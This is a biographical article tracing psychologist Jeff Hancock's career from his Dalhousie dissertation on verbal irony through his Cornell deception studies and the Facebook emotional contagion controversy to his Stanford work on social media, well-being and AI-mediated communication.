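# Jeff Hancock's Career from Dalhousie Psychology to Stanford Communication

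## Training in psychology at Dalhousie, to 2002

Jeffrey T. Hancock is a psychologist who studies how communication technology affects the way people use language, deceive and trust one another. According to Stanford University's *Jeff Hancock* profile, he is the Harry and Norman Chandler Professor of Communication, founding director of the Stanford Social Media Lab (a research group on the psychology of social media and AI) and director of the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center. He joined Cornell University in 2002, just after finishing a doctorate in psychology at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and moved to Stanford in 2015.

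Much of Hancock's early work concerned computer-mediated communication, which is communication through a device or network, such as email, text chat or social media. Around 2000, most of it was plain text. Typed conversations lack voice, facial expressions and gestures, so psychologists compared them with face-to-face ones to learn what effect those cues have. Boucher, Hancock and Dunham (2008) describe two older predictions about the effects of losing these cues in *Interpersonal Sensitivity in Computer-Mediated and Face-to-Face Conversations*. Social presence theory, from 1976, predicts that people will struggle to follow a partner's reactions and feelings through a medium with so few cues. The status equalization hypothesis predicts that rank will matter less online because people can't see signs of it such as expensive clothes or a big office. By the late 1990s, experimenters had found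 evidence both for and against the equalization hypothesis.

### Customs work and the way into research

Hancock received his first degree, in psychology, from the University of Victoria in 1996. He told Lee (2018), in *Interview with Jeff Hancock*, that he got into research by accident. An older student asked him and a friend to take part in a cognitive science study. They spent less than twenty minutes reacting to stimuli on a computer, then learned that their textbook described another version of the same experiment. This made research seem like something they could do. His adviser made him take some time before a PhD, and he went to Japan, where he saw email catch on and came across ICQ, an early instant messenger that let users see who else was online. He started at Dalhousie in 1997. Philip J. Dunham supervised his doctorate there, according to *Jeffrey T. Hancock*, an entry in Neurotree,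 an online family tree of academics.

Before his doctorate, Hancock worked as a Canadian customs officer, though sources differ on when. In *The future of lying*, a TED talk he gave in Winnipeg in 2012, he placed the job in the mid-1990s. His biography at Stanford Bio-X, a research institute at the university, dates it only to before the PhD, while other accounts put it during his undergraduate years. It was probably during those years, because he finished one degree in 1996 and started the next in 1997, with time in Japan in between, which left little time for another job. But he gave no exact dates in either the talk or the interview, so the timing remains uncertain.

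In the talk he joked that he had defended the border with a stamp. He said his customs work had taught him that "most of what I thought I knew about deception was wrong." His main example was that people in almost every culture watch a speaker's eyes for signs of lying, though some fifty years of research had found no reliable cue there or anywhere else. He added that people who judge whether a statement is a lie are right about 54 percent of the time. Hancock called the lack of a reliable cue one of the hard lessons of his time in customs. The figures come from laboratory research, however, and he was speaking more than fifteen years after the job, when he was already well known for studying lies.

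Hancock's doctoral research was about irony rather than lying. The two are similar in that the speaker says something false, but an ironist, unlike a liar, hopes the listener won't believe it.

### The dissertation on irony

Hancock (2002), in *The production and use of verbal irony*, began from the asymmetry of affect, which earlier researchers had found repeatedly. People understand ironic criticisms (positive words, negative meaning) more easily than ironic compliments (negative words, positive meaning). For example, listeners easily detect the irony when a speaker calls a terrible meal "wonderful food", but find it harder to catch when a speaker calls a delicious meal "disgusting food".

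Matthews, Hancock and Dunham (2006) described the usual explanation, which was based on expectations, in *The Roles of Politeness and Humor in the Asymmetry of Affect*. An ironic remark alludes to an expectation or norm that events have just broken, and people mostly expect things to go well. So when dinner is awful, listeners understand "wonderful food" as irony because it alludes to the good meal everybody had hoped for. But "disgusting food" has no broken expectation to allude to when dinner is delicious, unless somebody had predicted a bad meal.

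Nearly all the evidence for this came from people reading or hearing irony. Hancock ran four experiments to find out whether the same asymmetry appears when people produce irony spontaneously and, if so, why.

The first gave speakers equal opportunities to make ironic criticisms and ironic compliments. They still made more criticisms, by a robust margin. This rules out the explanation that people make more ironic criticisms simply because they have more occasions to criticize.

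Experiments 2 and 3 used real conversations between two people, with the speaker's expectations either confirmed or violated. In Experiment 2 the partners were strangers. They made more ironic criticisms than ironic compliments, as before, but violating the speaker's expectations did not increase irony. In Experiment 3 the partners were friends. They showed the same asymmetry, but violated expectations did increase their use of irony. Hancock suggested that people may need to know each other a little before a violated expectation prompts them to be ironic. That seems plausible, though the evidence is a comparison between two separate experiments.

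Experiment 4 tested a different explanation for the asymmetry, that ironic compliments are harder to put together because the speaker has to negate something already negative. Hancock required participants to be ironic, which took away the choice and held constant their expectations and their concern for politeness. If ironic compliments were harder to put together, participants should have had more trouble with them, but they produced the two kinds of irony evenly. Mental difficulty is therefore an unlikely cause, and the asymmetry seems to come from what speakers choose to say.

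Hancock concluded that people are more likely to be spontaneously ironic when the situation is negative, when events have violated a specific expectation, and when they know their partner. The role of expectations was the least certain of the three. In *Asymmetries in the use of verbal irony*, published the same year, Kreuz and Link (2002) found the same asymmetry between negative and positive situations in comprehension, but concluded that expectations were irrelevant to it. They broadly agreed with Hancock about acquaintance, finding that readers understood a remark faster, and rated it more ironic, when the speaker shared a lot of common ground with the person addressed.

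In the dissertation research, speakers also made fewer ironic compliments than ironic criticisms, even when a good outcome broke a specific negative expectation and an ironic compliment should have come naturally. Expectations alone could not explain this difference, and Hancock returned to it in the 2006 paper with Dunham and Jacqueline Matthews, of the University of Toronto. One possible explanation was politeness, because putting a criticism in positive words might soften it, while putting a compliment in negative words only spoils it.

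Matthews and colleagues noticed that earlier tests of this idea had compared ironic remarks only with blunt ones and had left out silence, which polite people often choose. They wrote eight short scenarios. In one, your friend Dave, a star of the university hockey team, gets a chance to win $100 with a shot from center ice and misses by a mile. You can say "Great shot, Dave," tell him that he sucks, or keep quiet. Thirty-one Dalhousie undergraduates rated the politeness of such replies from 1 to 7. For the scenarios that invited criticism, ironic replies averaged 3.53 and blunt ones 3.30, a negligible difference, while silence was rated most polite, at 5.13. Further experiments asked participants which reply they would actually choose, and humor, but not politeness, was a significant factor in choosing irony. Choices on a questionnaire are further from real talk than the conversations in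 the dissertation, but these results do weaken the politeness explanation, which Hancock was still considering in 2002.

### Text chat and the work with Philip Dunham

In the 2018 interview, Hancock said that for his doctorate he had studied how people understand irony and sarcasm online and how they form impressions of each other there. But the dissertation's summary is about irony in general and does not mention computers. His work on online communication appears in a set of papers he published alongside the dissertation, mostly with Dunham.

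The earliest paper, *The importance of coordination devices in text-based, task-oriented conversations* (Hancock, 1999), examined how people take turns in text chat, where they can't use the glances, pauses and intonation that they rely on face to face. Pairs solved a figure-matching task using one of two chat programs. One transmitted each character as the writer typed it. The other was ordinary Internet Relay Chat, where the writer composes a message privately before sending it. Pairs on Internet Relay Chat did better at the task, and those on the character-by-character program used more words to sort out whose turn it was.

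Hancock and Dunham (2001) followed this up in *Language Use in Computer-Mediated Communication*, comparing 37 typed dialogues with and without a simple turn marker. With the marker, partners understood each other more easily and needed fewer verbal devices to stay coordinated. The researchers checked whether one group had talked more or had traded accuracy for speed, but neither possibility explained the result well. The result supported psycholinguist Herbert Clark's proposal that trouble at the low level of turn-taking leads to trouble at the higher level of meaning. It also showed that a small interface feature can serve some of the functions of a glance in face-to-face conversation.

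Their second paper of that year, *Impression Formation in Computer-Mediated Communication Revisited* (Dunham and Hancock, 2001), examined the impressions people form of strangers they know only through text. Eighty participants talked in pairs, either by live text chat or face to face, and then rated their partner's personality. Dunham and Hancock used the ratings to measure the breadth of each impression, meaning how comprehensive it was, and its intensity, meaning how strong the judgments were. Participants who had chatted by text formed less comprehensive but more intense impressions than those who had talked face to face.

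That second finding is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats text as just a fainter version of a face-to-face meeting. It fits better with communication researcher Joseph Walther's hyperpersonal model, in which people online choose carefully what to show of themselves, their partners fill the gaps with exaggerated guesses, and each then begins to behave in line with the other's guesses. Hancock was still using the idea in 2018, when he told Lee that someone who knows only that a person is a liberal tends to infer that this is all there is to them. The 2001 study left open whether the intense impressions were accurate, because it measured breadth and intensity instead.

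### What carried over to Cornell

Hancock's best-known research at Cornell was on deception, but he went on publishing on irony and impressions there for several years.

The first of these later papers, *Verbal irony use in face-to-face and computer-mediated conversations* (Hancock, 2004), found that people used more irony in text chat than they did face to face. They did not seem to misunderstand it any more often, even though listeners at a keyboard gave less feedback about whether they had understood. These results contradicted the seemingly safe prediction that people would use less irony in text chat and misread it more often. Speakers signal irony partly by tone of voice and watch the listener to see whether it has been understood, so irony should be riskier when they can do neither.

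*LOL*, a short magazine article Hancock wrote the same year, reported about five times as much ironic humor in the typed conversations as in the spoken ones, on the same topics. He suggested that humor makes up for what text leaves out, because people who can't show a bond through a shared style of dress, for example, can still show that they find the same things funny. He offered this conjecture after a surprising result, and the comparison of typed with spoken irony can't confirm it by itself. He had stronger evidence about how people mark a joke in text. His research suggested that they use playful punctuation, such as an ellipsis or a row of exclamation marks, more often than emoticons.

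The 2008 paper, with Dunham and Eliane Boucher of Queen's University, examined how accurately people judge a partner's feelings and views of them. In its first experiment, pairs of students who had never met acted out an interview for a job in the university bookstore, one as boss and the other as subordinate, either by text chat or across a table. Afterward, each student filled in three versions of the same 13-item questionnaire, on how they felt, how their partner felt, and how their partner saw them. The researchers could then correlate one student's guesses with the other's answers. A score of 1 would mean perfect accuracy, and 0 would mean none.

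Boucher and colleagues analyzed 40 pairs. Accuracy averaged 0.46 by text and 0.40 face to face, a difference that was not significant, which counts against social presence theory. Status differences were larger online. On a seven-point scale, bosses and subordinates rated their own dominance 3.21 points apart after typing and only 1.55 points apart after talking in person. This is the opposite of equalization, and, as the researchers noted, it matches the intensified impressions of 2001. They also raised a simpler explanation, that students may find it easier to play the boss when nobody is looking at them. Because the roles were make-believe, the result may not carry over to real bosses.

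The typists may have filled in the questionnaires from a shared stereotype of bosses and underlings, not from any impression of each other. To check, the researchers ran a second experiment with 40 new pairs, called the partners "A" and "B", and had them discuss whether students should hold jobs during the school year. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, but the averages were 0.32 by text and 0.48 face to face. With only twenty pairs in each condition, a real difference of that size could easily go undetected, so this result supports equal accuracy less strongly than the first experiment did.

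Both experiments concerned temporary states, such as whether a partner had felt comfortable or had enjoyed the conversation. The findings may not apply to lasting traits. Boucher and colleagues cited a 2002 study of internet chat rooms in which people rated their partners as more extraverted, and less agreeable and conscientious, than the partners rated themselves.

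## Deception research and teaching at Cornell, 2002 to 2015

At Cornell, Hancock continued his work on irony and began studying the lies people tell by phone, email and instant message. ABC News' *Study* (2004) introduced him as an assistant professor of communication in February 2004. He was still one in March 2006, when Baird (2006) reported on a talk he gave in Pensacola, Florida. By July 2014 he was a full professor of communication and information science and co-chair of the Information Science department, according to *MSR Faculty Summit 2014 Ethics Panel Recap* (Gray, 2014). A 2014 conference listing gives the same titles and also lists him as co-director of Cognitive Science. He had held that post since at least his time as associate professor, according to the undated speaker's biography for his talk *The Brand New World of Lying*.

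Stern Strategy Group's *Jeffrey Hancock*, a speakers' bureau page, says he left Cornell as an associate professor of cognitive science and communication. That title is probably out of date, since The Good Men Project's *Jeff Hancock and the Future of Lying* used almost the same words for him while he was at Cornell, and Stanford University agrees with the 2014 listings. He must have become an associate professor after March 2006 and a full professor by July 2014, but the exact years are uncertain.

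### The diary study

In the early 2000s, two theories made opposite predictions about which medium people lie in most. Media richness theory holds that people handle ambiguous tasks through media with many cues and quick feedback. Lying is an ambiguous task, so people should lie most face to face and least by email. Psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues argued that lying makes people uncomfortable, so liars should prefer media that keep the other person at a distance and should lie most by email.

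In the 2004 conference paper *Deception and Design*, Hancock and his graduate students Thom-Santelli and Ritchie objected that both theories rank media along a single dimension. They proposed that three features of a medium affect how often people lie. People should lie more when the medium is immediate, because most lies are unplanned. For example, a friend asks what you think of his new shirt, and you have to say something. People should lie less when they leave a record that somebody could check later. And they should lie more when the medium separates the speakers, because you can't claim to be working on a report if your colleague can see you surfing the web.

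To test this, 30 students from communication courses kept diaries for seven days. They recorded their social interactions and every lie, defined as any intentional attempt to mislead someone. Answers like "fine" to "How are you?" didn't count. Two students were excluded because they didn't follow the instructions. The other 28 reported a total of 1,198 interactions and 310 lies, or about 1.6 lies per person per day.

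| Medium | Immediate | Leaves no record | Separates speakers | Interactions with a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | 37% |
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | No | 27% |
| Instant messaging | Mostly | No | Yes | 21% |
| Email | No | No | Yes | 14% |

The rate of lying was significantly higher by phone than face to face, and significantly lower by email. The instant messaging rate did not differ significantly from the face-to-face rate. The three features predict this order, but neither of the older theories does.

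Each percentage is the rate of lying within one medium. ABC News missed this when it reported that the phone was involved in 37 percent of the deception. The students told 202 of their 310 lies face to face because they did most of their talking that way.

Hancock and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small and consisted only of students. The problem is worst for email, because the students told only nine lies by email all week. They also found that frequent email users told more lies by email, and suggested that people may lie more as they get used to a medium. But the study counted total lies rather than lies per message, so frequent users may have told more lies because they wrote more emails.

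The recording rules also excluded short honest exchanges. Students recorded an interaction only if it lasted ten minutes, was an email that took ten minutes to write, or contained a lie. This pushes up the rates of lying, perhaps more for some media than for others. Hancock and colleagues suggested calibrating lie-detection software to flag about 14 percent of emails. Most emails take far less than ten minutes to write, so that figure would be much too high for an ordinary inbox.

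A second diary study produced the same order, with the most lies on the phone and the fewest in email. Hancock and Gonzales reported in *Deception in computer-mediated communication* that what people lied about also differed by medium. They lied more about what they were doing on the phone and more about their feelings face to face. Email lies were mostly explanations. Hancock told The Cornell Daily Sun that students usually sent these to professors to account for late or incomplete work.

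Other researchers got different results when they asked people to imagine lying. In one study, participants said they would lie more by email than face to face. In another, managers preferred to lie face to face, then by phone, then by email, as media richness theory predicts. Hancock and Gonzales pointed out that choosing a medium for a planned lie is different from lying spontaneously in conversation. They also noted that many diary keepers believed they had lied most by email, when their own records showed the opposite. This is a good reason to prefer diaries to hypothetical questions, though diaries still depend on people noticing and admitting their lies.

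### Markowitz's replication

Markowitz (2021), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Deception and Design*, repeated the diary study with 250 people and a newer set of media: face-to-face talk, phone, video chat, texting, social media and email. Participants again told the most lies per interaction over media that were immediate, left no record and separated the speakers, which now included video chat as well as the phone. They again told the fewest by email. However, the differences between media were small, and differences between people explained more of the variation. In *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, published in The Conversation, Markowitz concluded that a person's tendency to lie matters more than whether they are emailing or talking on the phone.

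He also raised an explanation that neither study could rule out. People may use different media for different relationships, perhaps emailing only colleagues and saving video chat for friends. If so, some of the apparent effect of the medium is due to the relationship.

The video result casts doubt on one piece of advice in the 2004 paper. Hancock and colleagues had expected videoconferencing to reduce lying, because it shows people's surroundings and so restores some of the constraints of being in the same room. Markowitz found that it was among the media with the most lies. FORRT's *Deception and design*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists his study as the only replication and marks it successful. That label is fair for the order of the media. But Markowitz is a former doctoral student of Hancock's, according to Neurotree, so a replication by an unconnected group would be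 valuable.

### Dating profiles and fake hotel reviews

Diaries rely on people to report their own lies. In his next studies Hancock looked for lies that he could check against something else.

Dating profiles suited deception research because they contain facts that a researcher can check. Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008), in *Separating Fact From Fiction*, measured the height and weight of 80 online daters in a laboratory and checked their ages on their driver's licenses. About eight in ten had given at least one inaccurate figure in their profiles, but most of the errors were small. Men lied more about height and women more about weight. The daters also rated the accuracy of their own profiles, and these ratings tracked the measured errors, so they seem to have known when their figures were inaccurate.

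Catalina Toma, then Hancock's doctoral student, and her co-authors argued that the lies were small because daters want to look attractive but also hope to meet the people reading their profiles, who would notice if they were three inches shorter than they had claimed. People who had told very large lies may not have volunteered to be weighed, so the study probably understates the worst cases. Photographs were less accurate than the figures. In *Putting Your Best Face Forward* (Hancock and Toma, 2009), independent judges rated about a third of 54 daters' profile photographs as inaccurate.

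Fake reviews are harder to check because nobody else can tell whether a stranger stayed in a hotel. Hancock and the computer scientists Myle Ott, Yejin Choi and Claire Cardie addressed this problem in their 2011 paper *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, which they treated as genuine. Then they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write 400 glowing reviews of the same hotels without having stayed there.

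Three students who read a sample of the reviews did little better than chance, with accuracy between 53 and 62 percent. The team then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new ones. It used counts of single words and word pairs, along with categories of words that psychologists associate with processes such as emotion and thought. The team tested it on reviews of hotels left out of the training data, and it sorted nearly 90 percent of them correctly.

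The genuine reviewers wrote more about space and concrete details, such as the size of the bathroom. The fake reviewers, who had not stayed at the hotels, wrote more about the reason for the trip and who came along, using words like "husband" and "vacation." They also used "I" more often, although earlier research had suggested that liars avoid it.

The result was impressive for 2011, but it applied to a narrow case. All the reviews were positive, half were fake by design, and amateurs paid about a dollar each wrote the fakes. A professional might write differently, and on a real site with far fewer fakes, the same error rate would mean falsely accusing many honest guests. The study also came years before AI-written text, which Hancock would study at Stanford.

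### The TED talk, students and awards

Hancock drew this work together for a general audience in his 2012 TED talk, where he argued that the internet may make people more honest. For most of history, spoken words vanished as soon as people said them, but people now leave a lasting record of much of what they say. He told The Good Men Project that the "searchability and permanence of information online may even keep us honest."

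According to Trend Hunter's *Jeff Hancock's Deception Keynote Explores Three Types of Lies* (2012), Hancock described three new kinds of lie that had come with the technology. People tell "butler lies" to manage their availability, for example by texting "on my way" before they have left. A "sock puppet" is an invented identity, such as the false name an author uses to praise his own book. The third kind came from crowds paid to post messages, much as the Mechanical Turk workers had been for the hotel study.

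The diary and dating studies fit the thesis, since people lied least in email and told only small lies in profiles that a date could check. But a study from Hancock's group suggests a weaker version of it. In *The Effect of LinkedIn on Deception in Resumes* (2012), Guillory and Hancock asked 119 people to write a traditional resume, a private LinkedIn profile or a public one. The public profiles contained just as many lies overall, but fewer about work experience, which former colleagues could contradict, and more about hobbies.

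Several of Hancock's doctoral students became his co-authors, including Jamie Guillory. Neurotree also lists Toma, later at the University of Wisconsin–Madison; Natalie Bazarova, later at Cornell; and Amy Gonzales, later at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Gonzales wrote the chapter on deception with him. The two also published *Mirror, Mirror on My Facebook Wall* (2011), in which students who had looked at their own Facebook profiles reported higher self-esteem than students who had not.

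Stern Strategy Group lists four teaching awards from these years, without dates:

- Cornell's Rising Star Faculty Award
- the Merrill Presidential Outstanding Educator Award
- the Young Faculty Teaching Excellence Award of Cornell's College of Agriculture and Life Sciences, which houses the communication department
- the Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Teaching of the State University of New York (SUNY)

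### The Facebook experiment

Hancock's most controversial study grew out of an older question about whether people can catch each other's moods through text alone. Psychologists call the spread of moods between people emotional contagion, and many doubted that it could happen through text. Hancock thought it could, and Facebook had been following his research. Journalism professor Jay Rosen recounted in PressThink's *Why do they give us tenure?* (2014) that researchers at the company wanted to test a common belief that friends' happy news makes people feel worse about their own lives, and that they invited Hancock to collaborate.

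Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, had run the experiment on 689,003 users from January 11 to 18, 2012. He changed their News Feed, the page where Facebook shows a selection of friends' posts, by reducing the number of positive posts for one group and the number of negative posts for another.

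A program classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Each time a user opened the feed, the program left out each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the user's ID number. The posts remained on the friends' own pages, and Kramer did not touch private messages. He also added nothing to the feeds, so Stern Strategy Group is wrong to say the study flooded them with negativity. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The groups needed separate controls because positive words appeared in 46.8 percent of posts and negative words in 22.4 percent.

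The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. When Kramer removed positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When he removed negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

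These results count against the belief that friends' good news gets people down, at least on average and over a week. It is less clear whether they show emotional contagion, because the researchers measured words, not feelings. Psychologist John Grohol, quoted in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, objected that they had trusted their tools too much. A simple word counter can score "not happy" as positive, for example. Users may also have matched the tone of their feed without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argued that imitation could not fully explain the results, because removing negative posts also led people to write more positive words, but such crossover effects were the weakest in the study.

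### Consent and ethics review

Public criticism of the Facebook study began in late June 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, part of a textbook on social research, critics complained mainly that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that the study had not gone through meaningful outside ethics review. Kramer and colleagues had written in the paper that accepting Facebook's data policy constituted informed consent. In Good Authority's *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical?*, two researchers who use deception in their own experiments on emotion also objected that Facebook never told participants about the deception afterward. They tell their own participants, and they argued that Facebook could easily have done so by email.

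Cornell maintained that its ethics board did not need to review the study. In a statement reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), the university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, not user data. The board had therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research. Michelle Meyer, a professor quoted in VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, agreed that federal policy did not require a review.

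That may be right under the rules, but it fits poorly with the paper, in which all three authors took credit for designing the research. Cornell described Hancock and Guillory's contribution before the analysis as "initial discussions." Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for the journal, told a reporter that the authors had indicated that their university board had approved the study, but the board had decided that the study fell outside its remit. As a result, a leading journal published an experiment on nearly 700,000 people without any university board having judged its risks.

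In July the journal's editor-in-chief responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). He noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, and that those rules did not stop the authors from using its data. He defended the decision to publish but called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

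### Hancock's response

Hancock first discussed the affair at length on July 14, 2014, on a panel that Mary Gray of Microsoft Research had organized for other researchers. He had received a couple of hundred emails. Many people were furious that anyone would alter their News Feed, and he took this to mean that they had thought of it as an objective window onto their friends' lives. Others told him how much they depended on it, including one who had learned from it that a good friend's father had died. Hancock said the News Feed's importance to people had caught him off guard, "even though maybe in hindsight it shouldn't have."

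He accepted on the panel that the study had violated people's sense of autonomy. Emotions were special, he said, and researchers who worked on them without consent or debriefing could do harm beyond the participants. In August, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Professor Involved in Facebook Study Affecting 700,000 Unknowing Users* (2014), he called informed consent "the bedrock of a lot of social science" but said that researchers could waive it when the risk was minimal. He had reasoned the same way before the experiment, because Facebook changed people's feeds all the time, usually by much more. The weakness of this argument is that most users did not know Facebook did so, as he had learned from the emails.

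By October he had gone further, saying at an event in New York that he would not do the study if he could do it over. He also said that police had come to his home that summer to discuss how to keep him safe, that callers had demanded that Cornell's president fire him, and that he had lain awake wondering whether he had done something deeply wrong.

Rosen, who was in the audience, gave Hancock credit for coming but found it shocking that a scholar of communication had been surprised by how personally people take their News Feed. He also asked why a tenured professor had stayed out of the public debate for six weeks. Hancock answered that he had kept quiet because he was frightened, had no training for anything like it and did not know what to do. The July panel fell within those six weeks, but Gray had asked that nobody record it for public circulation, and she did not post the transcript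 until August.

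## The move to Stanford and the Social Media Lab, from 2015

Hancock left Cornell for Stanford's Department of Communication in 2015, the year after the Facebook controversy. There is no evidence that the controversy led to the move. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center*, a February 2023 announcement, and Stanford's biographies of him mention the move without giving a reason.

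At Stanford he became a Harry and Norman Chandler Professor of Communication, a senior post funded by a permanent gift. The university's *Endowed Positions at Stanford* lists two current holders, Hancock and Frederick Turner. Harry and Norman Chandler were father and son, and both published the *Los Angeles Times*. Norman belonged to Stanford's class of 1922, according to Stanford Magazine's *Publisher Who Couldn't Get Enough Competition*.

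The date of Hancock's appointment to the chair is unknown. His 2017 speaker's biography for the South by Southwest festival and the introduction to a July 2019 interview with the Psychology of Technology Institute both call him simply a professor. The earliest dated use of the Chandler title is in Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), an article published that May by the university's institute for human-centered AI. He may therefore have received the chair between July 2019 and May 2020, but short biographies often leave such titles out. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's page on his lab, which lists papers from April 2023, still calls him just "Professor in the Department of Communication."

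### The lab and its people

According to Stanford, Hancock founded the Stanford Social Media Lab in the year he arrived. The lab relies on behavioral experiments and computational linguistics, which uses computer programs to analyze language, mostly by counting or classifying word patterns. He had used both methods at Cornell, where his computational work included the program that sorted hotel reviews.

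Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford Social Media Lab* lists the group's three research areas as technology and well-being, misinformation and trust, and AI-mediated communication. AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages on a person's behalf. In November 2019 the lab also posted summaries of projects on smaller subjects: what people over 65 think of technology, why people believe their phones are addictive, and what search engines return for political queries.

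Hancock's 2017 biography lists the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense as funders of his research. The Stanford Social Media Lab's *Digital Strength*, a project that brings digital literacy training to communities, lists the Army Research Office, Google Research and Stanford HAI as funders of Sunny Xun Liu, the lab's director of research. Liu has a doctorate in mass communication from Michigan State University and was an associate professor at California State University, Stanislaus, before coming to Stanford. She studies the psychological effects of social media and AI, and how the design of social robots affects how people see them. Digital Strength's advisers include retired technology executives and a physician who helped lead her hospital's task force on COVID-19 vaccine acceptance.

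According to the Stanford Institute for Research in the Social Sciences, Hancock was also faculty director of Stanford's Center for Computational Social Science from 2016 to 2018 and stayed on its executive committee until 2019.

Several of Hancock's students and younger collaborators have continued one of the lab's themes. David Markowitz, who repeated the diary study, kept studying deception. Neurotree also lists Megan French, who worked on an experiment about trust in Airbnb hosts. Ryan Moore and Ross Dahlke, both doctoral students in the lab, used records of the websites people visit to study misinformation. They and Hancock published papers in 2023 on visits to untrustworthy sites during the 2020 US election and on "pink slime" sites, which imitate local newspapers. The lab's publication list also includes a 2025 paper, with Dahlke as first author, on the language and topics of misinformation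 in the news people read.

Danaé Metaxa worked with Hancock on algorithm audits, in which researchers test a system from outside by giving it inputs and recording the outputs. Their policy brief, *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI*, reviews the method's history and recommends good practices. Metaxa later became a faculty adviser to a University of Pennsylvania group that, according to Penn MEDIATED's *A MEDIATED Feed*, is building tools to track how language models respond on political issues over time. Such tracking suits language models because companies can change them without announcing it.

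### Social media and well-being

Hancock's largest project on social media began with an automatic alert that told him when other researchers cited his work. According to Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation* (2019), the citations puzzled him because some papers reported that Facebook made people anxious and others that it strengthened their social ties. To find out which was right, he and his team carried out a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 226 papers published between 2006 and 2018, with data on more than 275,000 people.

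The pooled correlation between social media use and well-being was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Hancock told the Psychology of Technology Institute that the team had "a very precise estimate" of the effect, "and it is zero."

That zero is an average over six outcomes, some good and some bad. People who used social media more reported slightly more depression and anxiety, but not more loneliness. They also reported better relationships, and this was the strongest link, at 0.20. Social media use had no clear connection with a sense of meaning in life or enjoyment of the moment. Hancock described social media to Scientific American as "essentially a trade-off," which summarizes these results better than the average does.

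The word "effect" also overstates what most of the studies could show. In social media research generally, about 80 percent of studies had measured people only once, so they could not separate cause from consequence, and most had relied on people's own estimates of their use. Hancock's team found only 24 studies that followed the same people over time. In those, people with higher well-being went on to use social media less, which suggests that part of the link comes from well-being affecting use.

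In *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2023) objected to treating these results as reassuring. He pointed out that for depression and anxiety alone, Hancock's team had found correlations between 0.10 and 0.15. The team had also combined boys and girls, although other research finds stronger links for girls. Haidt put the correlation for girls between 0.15 and 0.20. He argued that this is large for a health risk, since the correlation between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ is only about 0.11.

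He also made an argument that correlations of this kind cannot settle. Suppose a 12-year-old girl quits Instagram in 2015, when all her friends are on it. She may feel worse because she has lost touch with them, even if every girl in her class would be happier if none of them had joined. A study comparing heavy users with light users would then find little or no harm, because the harm falls on users and nonusers alike.

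Hancock told *The Atlantic* that there had been hundreds of studies, "almost all showing pretty small effects," a remark Haidt quoted in order to dispute it. Later work gives Hancock some support. Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues, in *There is No Evidence that Social Media Use is Correlated with Adolescent...*, pooled 46 studies of young people and found no link between social media use and problems such as depression and anxiety. Even a correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2 percent of the differences between people, and it doesn't show what causes them.

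This answers Haidt's point about size better than his point about whole groups of friends, because pooling more comparisons between individuals can't reveal a harm that all those individuals share. The meta-analysis is also dated, since its data end in 2018, before short videos became so central to social media. Dolan (2025), in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health*, reported on a newer review that associates heavy use of such videos with more anxiety, stress and depression. That is also a correlation, but Hancock's team could hardly have measured the use of these videos.

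Meanwhile the lab had begun to study people's beliefs about social media as well as their hours of use. Angela Lee, then a Stanford undergraduate and later Hancock's doctoral student, interviewed users and found that they differed in whether they thought social media was good or bad for them and whether they felt in control of it. She and Hancock then tested nearly 700 people in three studies. Those who felt in control reported less depression, stress and social anxiety, and more support from others, however much they said they used social media. A sense of control may protect people, but people who are already doing well may also feel more in control.

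In 2019 and 2020 Hancock held a design fellowship at Stanford Impact Labs, a university program that backs social research on public problems. Stanford University says he used it to start a project on technology and the well-being of young people. He went on to lead the Empowering Diverse Digital Citizens Lab, which the same program funds.

### From chatbots to AI-mediated communication

Hancock's work on AI at Stanford grew out of an interest in machines as conversation partners. In 2017, he and Byron Reeves, a colleague in communication, received a seed grant from the Institute for Research in the Social Sciences for a project called "Social Robots as Media."

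The next year he published an experiment with Annabell Ho, his doctoral student, and Adam Miner. People often feel better after telling someone about a worry, and Ho wanted to know whether this still happens when the listener is a chatbot. She explained in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that existing theory did not give a clear answer. A chatbot might help less because it can't really understand, or more because nobody is there to judge.

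The researchers randomly assigned 98 people to discuss either their feelings about a problem or just the facts, with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. A person wrote all the replies, so the partners differed only in what participants believed about them. Discussing feelings helped more than discussing facts. As *Replika in the Metaverse* summarizes the result, those who disclosed to a chatbot gained as many "emotional, relational and psychological benefits" as those who disclosed to a human.

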